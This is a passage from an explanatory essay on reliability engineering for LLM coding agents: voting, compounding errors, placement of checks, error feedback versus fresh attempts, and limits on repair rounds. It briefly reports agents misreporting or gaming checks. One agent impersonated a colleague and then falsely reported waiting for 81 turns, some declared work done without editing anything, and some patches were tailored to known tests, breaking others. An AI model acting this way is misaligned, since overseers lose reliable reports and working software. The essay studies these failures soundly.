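That improves the odds far more than multiplying them by a fixed number. If a single vote is right 99.9% of the time, a lead of two votes gives odds of about a million to one, and the whole puzzle has roughly a 35% chance of ending without an error. A lead of three gives odds of about a billion to one and raises that chance to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step. When p is below one half, voting lowers the odds, because the most common wrong answer can then win.

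The harness also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and drew a new one. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Few replies were that long, so discarding them hardly changed the average accuracy. The main benefit was that the first two votes were both wrong on fewer steps. With independent errors, this should have happened once or twice in the whole puzzle, but it happened much more often when the harness allowed long replies and repaired faulty formats. A formatting fault was often a sign that the model had become confused about the move itself, so repairing the format often meant counting a wrong vote.

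MAKER used these rules with a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and a lead of three votes, and it completed all the moves without an error. One step took 18 rounds of voting, far more than would be expected if errors were independent. The experiment shows that a long task can succeed even when the model sometimes makes mistakes.

Few tasks split as cleanly as the Towers of Hanoi, however. Each step in the puzzle has one right answer, short enough for the harness to compare replies exactly, and a few lines of text describe everything the next step needs. The steps are about equally difficult. Meyerson and colleagues also put the strategy in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. An agent fixing a bug has to decide what the steps are, and it may not learn until much later whether an early decision was right. Two correct fixes also rarely match word for word. A more general version of MAKER,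 in which agents also vote on how to break a task down, gave promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but that task also has exact answers.

### When one error leads to the next

The calculations so far assume that errors are independent. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead adopt the working hypothesis that one error makes later ones more likely. The best evidence they cite is an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell after researchers inserted wrong outputs into its history. They also cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. That comparison is weaker evidence because difficult files could cause both the first failure and the later ones.

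One of their examples shows how an error can spread. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. It renamed its chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting is reasonable after asking the right person, so a check that looked at each of those turns in isolation might have passed them all.

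Wang and colleagues also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. The first error typically appeared about a fifth of the way through the run. In 74 runs, the agents kept the wrong information and used it again. In 68, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only 7 of those. When agents responded to a problem, they usually changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief, and no response fully removed the error. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't be used to estimate how often agents recover in general or how much one error raises the chance of another. It does show that an error can persist for a long time while the information needed to correct it is available.

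Even when errors depend on one another, q^m gives the chance of a perfect m-step run if q is the chance that a step is right when all earlier steps were right, and no error can be undone. Errors after the first don't affect this result. But if q is an average over all steps, the formula can be far too pessimistic. For example, if 1% of all steps are wrong but every error falls in a tenth of the runs, about 90% of 100-step runs are perfect, while the formula gives 36.6%. A team that measures errors per step therefore also needs to know whether they cluster in particular runs.

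After the first error, a run's survival depends on how quickly something removes that error. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers, in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. Without any recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of removing the error, about 60% survive. A check that catches an error several steps late can still help if the agent then corrects the information the error left behind.

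The check's errors can also depend on each other. A false acceptance rate of 0.1 may mean that the check misses each kind of error one time in ten, or that it always misses one kind and always catches the rest. If the web shop's tests use only baskets of €40 and €60, they will miss the mistake at exactly €50 every time. For an agent that keeps making that mistake, a is 1, and neither retrying the step nor rerunning the tests will help.

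### Checking every step or only the end

We can use the same formula to compare a harness that checks each step with one that checks only the finished result. The next table uses the same 99% agent and assumes that every check has a false acceptance rate of 0.1 and no false rejections. When the final check rejects the result, the agent restarts the whole task.

| | Each step checked | Only the end checked | Both |
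|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps: accepted results that are right | 90% | 85% | 99% |
| 100 steps: average steps the agent performs | 101 | 233 | 110 |
| 1,000 steps: accepted results that are right | 36% | 0.04% | 85% |
| 1,000 steps: average steps the agent performs | 1,009 | about 10,000 | about 2,400 |

At 100 steps, checking only the end is a little less accurate than checking each step and makes the agent do more than twice as much work. At 1,000 steps it fails completely, because almost every run contains an error and the check eventually passes a faulty run. A perfect final check would prevent this, but the agent would need about 23,000 runs on average to produce a correct one.

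Meyerson and colleagues found the same growth for voting. A longer block of steps is less likely to be entirely right, so the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps in each block. If each step is 99% accurate, voting on blocks of 100 steps costs nearly three times as much as voting on single steps, and voting on blocks of 1,000 costs many thousands of times as much.

The table favours step checks in two ways. It includes the agent's work but not the work of running about a hundred checks instead of two or three, which varies with the type and order of the checks. It is also calculated as if a check on one step were as accurate as a check on the finished result. This is often false, because a half-finished change may not compile, and many steps, such as deciding which file to read, have no right answer that a program can test. But step checks don't need to be quite as good as final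 checks. In the 100-step case, a step check that passes up to 16% of wrong steps does as well as a final check that passes 10% of wrong results.

A final check can catch errors that no step check would find. In 56 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping. An agent can carry out every step of a wrong plan correctly, and only a comparison with the original request will reveal the problem. Restarting from the same plan wouldn't help, because the agent would repeat the fault. The 99% in the table for using both kinds of check is optimistic because it assumes the final check is as likely to catch errors the step checks missed as any others.

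The check has to come before any step that the harness can't undo. A final check can reject a bad code change and send the agent back to the start, but it can't recall an email or a payment.

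## Experiments on whether error feedback beats a fresh attempt

The harnesses at Spotify, Stripe and Wix send error messages back to the agent, whereas the calculations about retries assumed fresh attempts. An error message ought to help because it contains information about what went wrong. But a repair loop also gives the agent extra attempts, which raise the success rate even if the message is useless. To separate these two effects, an experiment has to compare the loop with the same number of fresh attempts, not with a single try.

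Whether error feedback appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested a small coding model that solved 56.6% of its tasks on the first try. It solved 68.8% with up to eight repair rounds, each showing the model its failed program and the test output, and 74.9% with up to eight fresh attempts instead. Repair with feedback was therefore 12.2 percentage points better than a single attempt but 6.1 points worse than repeated attempts without feedback.

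Error feedback and fresh attempts both rely on tests to decide when an attempt is good enough to stop. An experiment in which fresh attempts do better is therefore evidence about whether the harness should show the agent the test results, not about whether it should run the tests.

### An early warning about self-repair

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, made the equal-budget comparison with Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models that are now long out of date. They divided self-repair into four stages:

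1. A model writes one or more programs for the task.
2. The harness runs each program against the tests and collects the error messages.
3. A model explains in words why each program failed.
4. A model writes a corrected program, using the task, the failed program, the error message and the explanation.

Olausson and colleagues compared repair with fresh attempts using the same total number of programs, counting each first attempt and each repair as one program. Ten initial programs with one repair each, for example, were compared with 20 fresh attempts. On 300 tasks from APPS, a collection of programming problems from competitions and job interviews, GPT-4's pass rate with this arrangement was 1.05 times the rate for fresh attempts. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times the rate for the same number of fresh attempts.

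The same pattern appeared with the other models. Starting from more programs helped, but making more repairs to each program mostly did not. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of first attempts is more likely to include one that is nearly right. They found the same trends when they measured the budget in tokens to account for the explanations.

It was hard to predict when repair would beat a fresh attempt. Models repaired their programs more often on easy tasks, but a fresh attempt was also likely to succeed on those tasks.

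Better explanations of the failures made repair much more successful. Sixteen programmers wrote explanations for 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, two for each program, and GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. The share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% with GPT-4's own explanations to 52.6% with the human ones. GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. This part of the study shows that poor diagnosis limited repair, but not that repair with human help beats starting again, because it included no fresh attempts. With explanations from a stronger model, a weaker model's repairs did beat its own fresh attempts at every budget, although a team with access to the stronger model could ask it to write the program instead.

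### Feedback against a placebo

A repair prompt usually contains a notice that the attempt failed, the failed program, and details of the failure. Verma separated these parts by using a placebo, as drug trials do. The placebo prompt contained the failed program with only a notice that it was incorrect. Other retries used the original prompt alone, or added the test output. In a final version, which Verma calls reflection, the retry added the test output and an instruction to diagnose the fault in words before rewriting the code.

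The tasks were the 378 short Python problems of MBPP+, a version of the MBPP benchmark with many more tests. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The table shows the share of tasks solved after up to eight retries.

| | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Fresh attempts | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and bare notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
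| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with reflection | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

For the two smaller models, the bare notice did significantly worse than fresh attempts, by 6.1 and 6.9 points. Replacing it with real test output did not help the smallest model and added 2.6 points for the middle one and 0.8 for the largest, but none of these differences was significant. With the largest model, the four kinds of retry did not differ significantly. Fresh attempts also used the fewest output tokens at every size, while reflection used 2.5 times as many at 7 billion parameters and 5.5 times as many at 1.5 billion.

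The test output quoted inputs from the same suite that scored the programs, so any bias should have favoured feedback. The result also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a temperature of zero, the model returned the same program on every retry. Verma noticed this before the experiment and used a temperature of 0.8 for every retry. A harness that discards failed work needs some such source of variation.

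### How a failed program holds the model back

Verma attributes this to anchoring, meaning that a model shown an earlier attempt tends to make small edits to it instead of looking for another approach. Verma scored how similar the text of each attempt was to the previous one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Showing the model its failed program raised the average similarity by 0.30 to 0.38. The share of almost identical retries, those scoring above 0.95, rose from 2–14% to 33–68%.

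A high similarity score doesn't always indicate harm. The web shop's second attempt needed only `>=` in place of `>`, so a correct program would have been almost identical to the failed one. Anchoring does harm when the whole approach is wrong, because the model keeps refining that approach when it should start over. Similarity scores therefore can't show harm without the pass rates.

Reflection fits this account fairly well. It lowered the similarity by 0.04 to 0.12 compared with plain test output, and it did as well as or better than the other two prompts that contained the failed program. Verma also tested whether any extra code in the prompt would distract a small model, by adding two solved examples from other tasks to the first attempt. Accuracy did not change significantly at any size, which suggests that prompt length alone was not the problem.

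The penalty appeared again in DeepSeek-Coder, a model from another company. Across six configurations of the two model families, the penalty for showing the failed program fell from 13.8 points for the weakest model to 1.9 for the strongest. Verma attributes this to the quality of the failed attempts, since a better model's failed program is a better starting point. But a better model also has fewer failures to retry, which by itself shrinks the penalty. As a share of the tasks that failed at first, the penalty fell from about 17% to about 7%. Stronger models therefore seem to lose less from anchoring, but the trend is less steep than in the raw figures and is based on six configurations.

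### Tasks on which eight attempts had failed

A retry matters most when repeated independent attempts have already failed. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, therefore selected cases in which a model had written eight programs for a task and none had passed the visible tests. This produced 290 pairs of one task and one model. The tasks were short Python functions from MBPP+ and HumanEval+, and the three models had between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

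The model made four new attempts per unit with each kind of prompt. A unit counted as solved only if a program passed both the visible tests and a second set of tests that no prompt revealed. The facts in the table are up to six of the test cases that the failed program got wrong. The instruction was a statement that the model's solution had failed and a request for a corrected, different one.

| Added to the task in the prompt | Units solved, of 290 |
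|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 26 |
| Instruction | 23 |
| Failed program and instruction | 8 |
| Failed program, instruction and generic advice | 11 |
| Failed program, instruction and facts | 26 |
| Facts | 15 |

The generic advice was the placebo. It had the same layout and number of bullet points as the facts and came with the same failed program, but it contained no information about the task. Models did significantly better with the facts. They solved 22 units only with the facts and 7 only with the placebo. The information from the tests therefore helped models that could see the failed program.

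However, including the failed program without the facts cut the number of solved units from 26 to 8, and adding the facts only brought it back to 26. The instruction can't explain much of the drop, because the model still solved 23 units when it received the instruction without any code. İşcan considers anchoring a plausible cause but did not measure it. The prompts with code were also about three times as long as the others, which may have contributed.

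The models solved 26 units with fresh attempts and 26 with the full feedback, but only six units were in both groups, which left 20 that they solved with each method alone. These figures don't show that a harness would do better by mixing the methods than by making more attempts of one kind. Success was rare enough that two separate batches of fresh attempts would also have solved partly different units.

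Feedback also produced successes sooner, with 17 of its 26 coming in the first two rounds, compared with 8 for fresh attempts. Some of that gap must be luck. Fresh attempts solved 4 new units in each of the first two rounds and 11 in the fourth, although their prompt never changes and their success rate therefore had no reason to rise.

Feedback first seemed to work best on near misses, but new experiments did not confirm this. Facts with code solved ten more units than fresh attempts where the best earlier program had passed at least a third of the visible tests, but eight fewer where that program had passed none. İşcan found this pattern only by dividing up the results afterwards. In the new experiments on the near misses, even the most promising kinds of real feedback only tied with a placebo.

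### Does the content of the feedback matter?

Verma found no measurable benefit from the content of test output, while İşcan found a clear one. Differences in method could explain this. Verma retried every task that failed once, including many that a second try would solve anyway, whereas İşcan kept only tasks that had failed eight times. Verma showed the model its previous attempt, while İşcan showed it the program that had passed the most visible tests so far, which is a better starting point for a repair. İşcan's prompts could also list six failed cases.

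The results may also conflict less than they seem. In İşcan's study, providing facts led to 15 more solved units than the placebo did, or about 5% of the 290. In Verma's study, the smallest model failed 164 tasks at first, and solving another 5% of those would have raised its overall score by only about 2 points. The experiment could easily have missed a gain of about 2 points, since even the middle model's 2.6-point gain was not significant.

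İşcan and Verma both tested two of the same models on MBPP+, but the results are inconclusive. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 6 of 47 units with İşcan's facts and 2 with the placebo. The 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder solved 6 of 60 with the facts and 1 with the placebo. Both results favour the facts, but the counts are small, and Verma found no significant benefit from test output with either model. On a separate sample of 60 units, the placebo did slightly better than the facts. İşcan's finding about content is therefore less certain than the low p-value in the main sample suggests.

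The two studies agree on the more practical question. Showing a small model its failed program with no other information made results worse, and no form of feedback clearly beat fresh attempts. But both studies tested small models on short functions. Small models often misread error messages, and rewriting a ten-line function from scratch takes little more work than editing it. A strong agent that has spent an hour in a large codebase misreads errors less often and would have much more work to redo if it started over.

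### Larger models on short programs

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared fresh attempts with repair based on error feedback, allowing five attempts of each, on HumanEval with four models. Fresh attempts scored higher with Llama 3.1 8B (79.9% to 76.8%). Repair scored higher with two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% to 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% to 86.0%). Qwen3 32B scored 92.7% with both methods. These results are consistent with stronger models making better use of error messages.

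In this comparison, repairs ran at a temperature of zero and fresh attempts at 0.8, so the difference in scores may come partly from the temperature. The gap for the 70-billion-parameter model is also only four problems. Repair used fewer tokens with every model, but Arimbur drew five fresh samples for each problem, while a repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed. A harness could also stop fresh attempts once a program passed and save most of those tokens.

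Harder problems gave the opposite result. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that separate attempts consistently beat attempts made in sequence on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. This held for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model than those in the placebo studies, even when it saw the errors from running its previous program. Model strength alone evidently doesn't determine which method works better.

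### Agents working on longer tasks

For stronger agents, the best available comparisons tend to favour passing on what happened in the failed attempt over starting afresh. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini five attempts at each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The five attempts were independent in one condition, while in the other, each new attempt began with a summary of the previous one and whether it had passed the tests.

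| | Five fresh attempts | Five attempts in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 74.1% | 77.6% |
| Average | 82.0% | 87.1% |

The sequence did better with all three models, by an average of between four and five tasks. It was allowed the same number of attempts, but it needed extra computing because a model also had to read each failed run and write the summary. The same tests stopped the sequence and scored the work, so the scores could not show whether feedback had led agents to pass the tests without doing the task properly.

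Without test results, five fresh attempts did better than the sequence, solving 72.3% of tasks compared with 69.3%. The sequence barely improved on a single attempt, which solved 68.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise in a model's assessment of its own work. The two methods also selected answers differently. The model picked the best of its five fresh attempts, but the sequence always returned its last attempt, even if an earlier one had been right.

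Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, ran a similar test on real bugs in Python projects. GPT-5.4 mini made six first attempts at each of 75 bugs, and 181 of these attempts failed. Each failure then received several separate retries, each starting from the project's original files. Fresh attempts fixed the bug 29.8% of the time, while attempts that began with a shortened transcript of the failed one, including its final test output, fixed it 39.2% of the time. With the larger GPT-5.4, which left 85 failures, fresh attempts succeeded 43.5% of the time, and the transcript raised that rate by 10.6 percentage points.

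Neither gain was statistically significant. For the smaller model, the data were compatible with a benefit of anywhere from 0 to 19 points. The range was this wide because some failures were easy to fix under any condition and others were impossible. A smaller study could have been misleading. At an interim check after 46 bugs, the transcript was ahead by 18.6 points, an apparently significant result, but it was 5.9 points behind on the remaining 29 bugs.

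The records of the retries suggest that the transcript helped mainly by making agents more likely to edit source files, rather than by improving their diagnosis. The smaller model changed no source file in 31% of fresh attempts, sometimes because it immediately declared the job done. With the transcript, this fell to 14%. When agents edited a file that needed fixing, they succeeded about equally often, in 44% of fresh attempts and 46% of those with a transcript. Merely telling the agent that an earlier attempt had failed made no significant difference. Each attempt had a tight limit of eight responses, and agents starting fresh might give up less often with a higher limit.

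The transcript may also have made successful repairs more likely to break other tests. Ye and colleagues ran each successful repair against the project's full test suite and compared it with the developers' fix. Of the 71 repairs made with a transcript, 11 failed other tests that the developers' fix passed, compared with 3 of the 54 from fresh attempts. Excluding those repairs reduced the transcript's advantage from 9.4 points to 5.0. Some of the broken tests checked only formatting or speed, but the pattern was still present, though weaker, when those tests were excluded. An agent that has seen how its last patch failed may tailor its next one too narrowly to the tests it knows about.

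Both experiments restarted the agent in a clean environment and gave it a record of the earlier attempt. This setup falls between a fresh attempt and the repair rounds used at Spotify and Stripe, in which the agent continues from the files it has changed. The results support telling a strong agent about its failure, but they do not show that it should keep editing the failed code.

### What a restart throws away

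Starting again means repeating much more work when the attempt was long. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical failed attempt on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks in real repositories, took 134 steps and 48 minutes. Much of an attempt like that goes into finding the relevant files and learning how they fit together, which may be useful even if the edit was wrong.

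A harness can keep what an agent learned from reading the code and discard its failed edit. *PAUSE* (2026) returns a failed run to the point just before the agent first changed any source code, and a second model supplies a new plan. The agent then either resumes from that point, with its earlier reading still in the prompt, or starts a new run with the same plan. With one of the planning models, resuming used 41% fewer of the coding agent's tokens than starting a new run. It also solved more tasks, even though the new run had the full budget and the resumed run had only what was left. That smaller budget accounts for part of the token saving.

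The harness in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) stops a run that seems likely to fail and starts a new one without the old conversation, to avoid anchoring the agent to its earlier reasoning. The agent can still inspect the old code edits and adopt or ignore them. According to the paper, this worked better than a restart with nothing carried over, even with the same model.

Old edits can lower an agent's success rate, however, when it doesn't know that they failed. Li and colleagues gave five agents code that other agents had submitted as finished but that failed the hidden tests. The new agents received the original request and no hint that anything was wrong. On DeepSWE, their success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started from the untouched repository. In most of the failed runs, the same tests were failing at the end as at the start, although the agents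 passed most of those tests when they started without the old edits.

This looks like anchoring at the scale of a whole repository, but the experiment doesn't test error feedback, because the agents inherited code from other agents and received no message reporting a failure. No agent discarded the inherited changes and started over, although all of them could have. GPT-6 Sol identified a defect in the old code and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 sampled failed runs, far more often than the three other agents examined in the same way. It still scored 32 points lower on DeepSWE than it did from a clean start.

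## Experiments on what the error message says and how many repairs to allow

A team that uses repair rounds has to decide what to include in validator error messages and how many rounds to allow. Researchers have tested both choices, mostly with small or inexpensive models.

### Messages that list the valid options

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) varied only the error message. In its harness, VeriHarness, a model had to win short text games, each with three rooms, four objects and a goal two steps away. The model submitted a plan of up to four commands, which the harness ran from the start of the game. If a command was impossible at that point, the harness rejected the plan and called the model again, with a limit of four calls.

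In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The second command failed because the chest was already open. Here is that failure as a raw diagnostic and as a full repair message, slightly simplified:

```
Raw diagnostic
  Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state.

Full repair message
  location:      commands[1]      (counting from zero)
  observed:      open chest
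  alternatives:  close type 4 chest, ..., take spork from type 4 chest
```

The complete list contained 12 commands. The model's next plan ended with `take spork from type 4 chest` and won the game.

Ray and Goyal ran 50 games with each of two models. The table shows how many each model won.

| Message after a failure | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw diagnostic | 14 | 8 |
| Location and observed value | 18 | 9 |
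| Location, observed value and alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information in JSON | 36 | 29 |

Some of these successes came on the first call, before the model received any feedback. Excluding these, Qwen recovered from 6 of 42 failed plans with the raw diagnostic, 7 of 39 with the location and observed value, and 27 of 41 with the full message in JSON. The location and observed value probably added little because the model already had them. The raw diagnostic gave the command's number, and every retry prompt included the rejected plan.

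JSON and prose error messages led to almost the same number of wins, although the models needed somewhat fewer calls with JSON (130 instead of 147 for Qwen). A team can therefore choose the format that suits its logs.

### How much the list gives away

In the spork game, the list included the winning command, so the validator gave the model part of the answer, though not which of the 12 commands to use. If only one were right and the model guessed at random, it would find it within three retries 23% of the time, whereas Qwen recovered from 66% of its failures. But the list also showed that the spork was in the chest and gave the game's wording for a command the model had written as `take spork`. Ray and Goyal did not test whether giving the model such information before its first plan would have worked as well.

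The list helped the models avoid impossible commands more than it helped them plan. With the raw diagnostic, 35 of Qwen's 36 lost games ended on an impossible command, compared with 2 of 15 with the full message in prose. In most of the other 13, the commands were probably all possible but did not reach the goal.

A real validator can supply a list like this when the options are finite and it has access to them. A schema contains the permitted values of a field, a type checker tracks which properties an object has, and a database stores its column names. Wix's engineer proposed a reply of this kind, which lists S, M and L as the valid sizes. Some compilers also suggest the nearest existing name when a programmer misspells one.

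A failing test can't list the alternatives, because countless programs would pass it. It can report the expected value, such as a shipping fee of 0 for an order of 5,000 cents where the function returned 490. That helps an agent correct the function's logic, but it also lets the agent pass by adding a special case for exactly 5,000 cents. Hidden tests with other amounts would catch this.

An error message can only describe faults that the validator catches. Ray and Goyal also gave Qwen 15 programming tasks with one visible test each. Every first answer passed its visible test, so the harness never sent any feedback, even though one answer failed the hidden tests.

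### Smaller effects in programming

The content of the message has made much less difference in experiments on short programs. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study in which a model had one chance to repair a faulty Python program. GPT-4o repaired 57.5% of the programs when told only "The code is wrong. Please fix it." and 60.4% when it saw the test output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 62.5% and 66.6%, respectively. Both models did worse with linter output than with the bare message, perhaps because linter warnings are often unrelated to why a program gives the wrong answer.

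The test output helped more on harder tasks. It raised GPT-4o's repair rate from 35.7% to 42.1% on tasks drawn from real projects but made no real difference on HumanEval.

Lalonde and colleagues then tested GPT-4o-mini on 50 Java tasks. The model repaired 43 logic faults with the bare message and 41 with test output. For faults that stopped the program compiling, it repaired 46 with the bare message and 47 with the compiler's error. These faults may have been unusually easy because the same model had planted them. The Java test output also showed little more than that an assertion had failed.

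Error messages seem to help most when they contain a fact that the model can't work out from its prompt. In these programming tasks, the prompt already contained the code and a description of what it should do, so a capable model could often find the fault by reading. But in the text games, the model could not see the room its plan had led to. For an agent in a large codebase, the missing fact might be the name of a function in a file it hasn't opened. The agent could also search for the name, but that would take extra steps.

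The type of error is an unreliable guide to how easily a model will fix it. On HumanEval, Arimbur found that models eventually repaired about 77% of programs that failed because of an undefined name, but only 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) found that undeclared variables were among the hardest compilation errors to fix. After feedback, models fully fixed 5.3% of these, compared with 12.4% to 15.4% for six other types. A missing name may need only an import line, or the model may have to work out what the variable was supposed to hold.

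A harness can also ask the model to work out the cause of the error before rewriting the code. In Arimbur's experiment with two repair rounds, this step increased the gain from repair from 6.7 to 12.2 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B and from 9.8 to 11.6 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The larger model's first attempts also scored three points higher in the run with the diagnosis, so some of its improvement may be due to chance. *RefactorAssist* (2026) used a separate model to explain each failure and found that the quality of that model strongly affected the repair rate. This fits the earlier result that GPT-4 repaired more programs with human explanations than with its own.

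Complete systems often use more elaborate messages, but the effect of the messages alone is often unknown. The harness in *SAFEdit* (Tarshish, Ezra Gafniel and colleagues, 2026) uses pattern matching to turn a test log into a short report with the test's name, the type of failure, the expected and actual values, and a suggested action. Up to three repair rounds raised SAFEdit's success rate from 51.2% to 68.6%. A single agent with the same model, tests and repair limit reached 60.0%. However, SAFEdit also had a separate planning agent, and Tarshish and colleagues did not run it with raw logs.

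### Where the gains from more rounds stop

Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, allowed up to ten repairs in five tools, one of which was a simple chat-style prompt. They ran one tool, OpenCodeInterpreter, with and without the tests in its first prompt, which made six configurations. They ran each configuration with three low-cost models: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the increase in completed tasks after each repair, relative to the previous step and averaged across the models.

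| Tool and task | 1st repair | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, writing code | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter without tests in the first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
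| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Compounding these averages suggests that the first three repairs provided roughly two-thirds of the total gain for INTERVENOR, three-quarters for the simple prompt and over 90% for the other four configurations. With a fourth repair, the lowest share rises to about 80%.

The 871% increase shows how much the first repair can depend on the first prompt. Without the tests in that prompt, the model got the expected results only from failed tests. Much of its first repair probably came from using information that the other version included in the first prompt.

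Kiecker and colleagues did not repeat every run, so changes of a fraction of a per cent could be noise. More capable models may need fewer repair rounds. The study did not compare repairs with fresh attempts, so it doesn't show that repairing is the best use of the extra model calls.

Arimbur's counts show the same decline for seven models on HumanEval. Together, the models failed 229 times on their first attempts, and the first repair fixed 78 of those failures (34%). The second fixed 21 of the remaining 151 (14%), the third 16 of 130 (12%), and the fourth 4 of 114 (4%).

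Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, describe this decline with an exponential curve:

```
effectiveness of attempt t = E₀ × e^(−λt)
```

Here E₀ is the success rate of the first attempt and λ is the rate of decline. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ was 1.11, so effectiveness fell by 80% within two attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46, and the same fall took four attempts. The curve fitted most of the 18 models well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every task with too few repairs to fit a curve. A repair limit measured on one model may therefore be wrong for its successor.

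The right call limit also depends on the error message. On 15 of Ray and Goyal's games, neither model won more games with eight calls than with four when it received the raw diagnostic. With the full message, Llama's wins rose from 9 to 11 when the limit went from four calls to six. A team that improves its error messages should therefore retest its call limit.

### Why later rounds fail

Later repair rounds, like later fresh attempts, are left with the harder tasks. Agents also waste rounds by repeating themselves. *DUPLEX* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 223 failed attempts to fix real software issues and found repeated local behaviour, such as editing the same lines or rerunning similar commands, in 211. One agent made essentially the same edit 99 times. *Wink* (2026) describes similar loops in a deployed coding agent, including failed attempts to fix syntax errors that the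 agent itself had introduced. Agents may repeat themselves partly because they anchor to the failed code.

Deng and colleagues looked only at failed runs, so their count doesn't show that successful runs contain less repetition. *TensorBench* (2026) compared failed and successful runs. Codex 5.3 made a median of 13 edits in failed runs and 5 in successful ones, but for another agent, Qwen3, the numbers were nearly identical. Harder tasks may need more edits, so a high edit count alone is a poor reason to stop an agent.

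A new error message doesn't necessarily mean progress either. On one of Arimbur's problems, Llama 4 Maverick produced a wrong answer, an undefined-name error, two more wrong answers and finally a program that never finished. On another, Llama 4 Scout produced a type error, a wrong answer and another type error before solving the problem.

Repairs can also break parts of the program that worked. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (Ren, Bai and colleagues, 2026), teams of agents built web applications over three rounds, and an automated grader reported unmet requirements after each round. One messaging application scored 80.9 out of 100 after the second round. In the third round, the agents fixed profile editing and the documentation but broke user search, friend requests, message sending, unread counts and several group functions, and the score fell to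 66.0.

Across 300 runs, 82.0% of the later rounds raised the score, and 94.7% of runs ended with a higher score than they had after the first round. Some scores fell because the agents ran out of time in the middle of a change. The grader relied partly on a language model, so small changes in the score may not reflect real changes in the work.

A formula from Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, shows why repair becomes riskier as the work improves. They apply it to the chance that a whole answer is right, but it also works for the share of an application's features that work, b. If a repair round fixes each broken feature with probability α and breaks each working one with probability β, the expected change in b is:

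```
(1 − b)α − bβ
```

This is positive only when b is below α/(α + β). If a round fixes 40% of broken features and breaks 5% of working ones, the threshold is 89%. An application with 80% of its features working gains 4 percentage points on average, while one with 95% working loses nearly 3.

Wu and colleagues also ran a deliberate stress test of unconditional repair, with mismatched prompts and repairs applied even to right answers. A small model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 70.0% to 11.6% after five rounds. In a more favourable setting, five rounds raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%. An acceptance gate avoids most of the risk of spoiling right answers because it stops repair as soon as the work passes, but right answers that it wrongly rejects still go to repair.

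### Rules for stopping

These results support starting with a limit of two to four repairs, which a team can adjust after recording how many failures each round fixes. Stripe's limit is stricter, allowing one repair between two CI runs.

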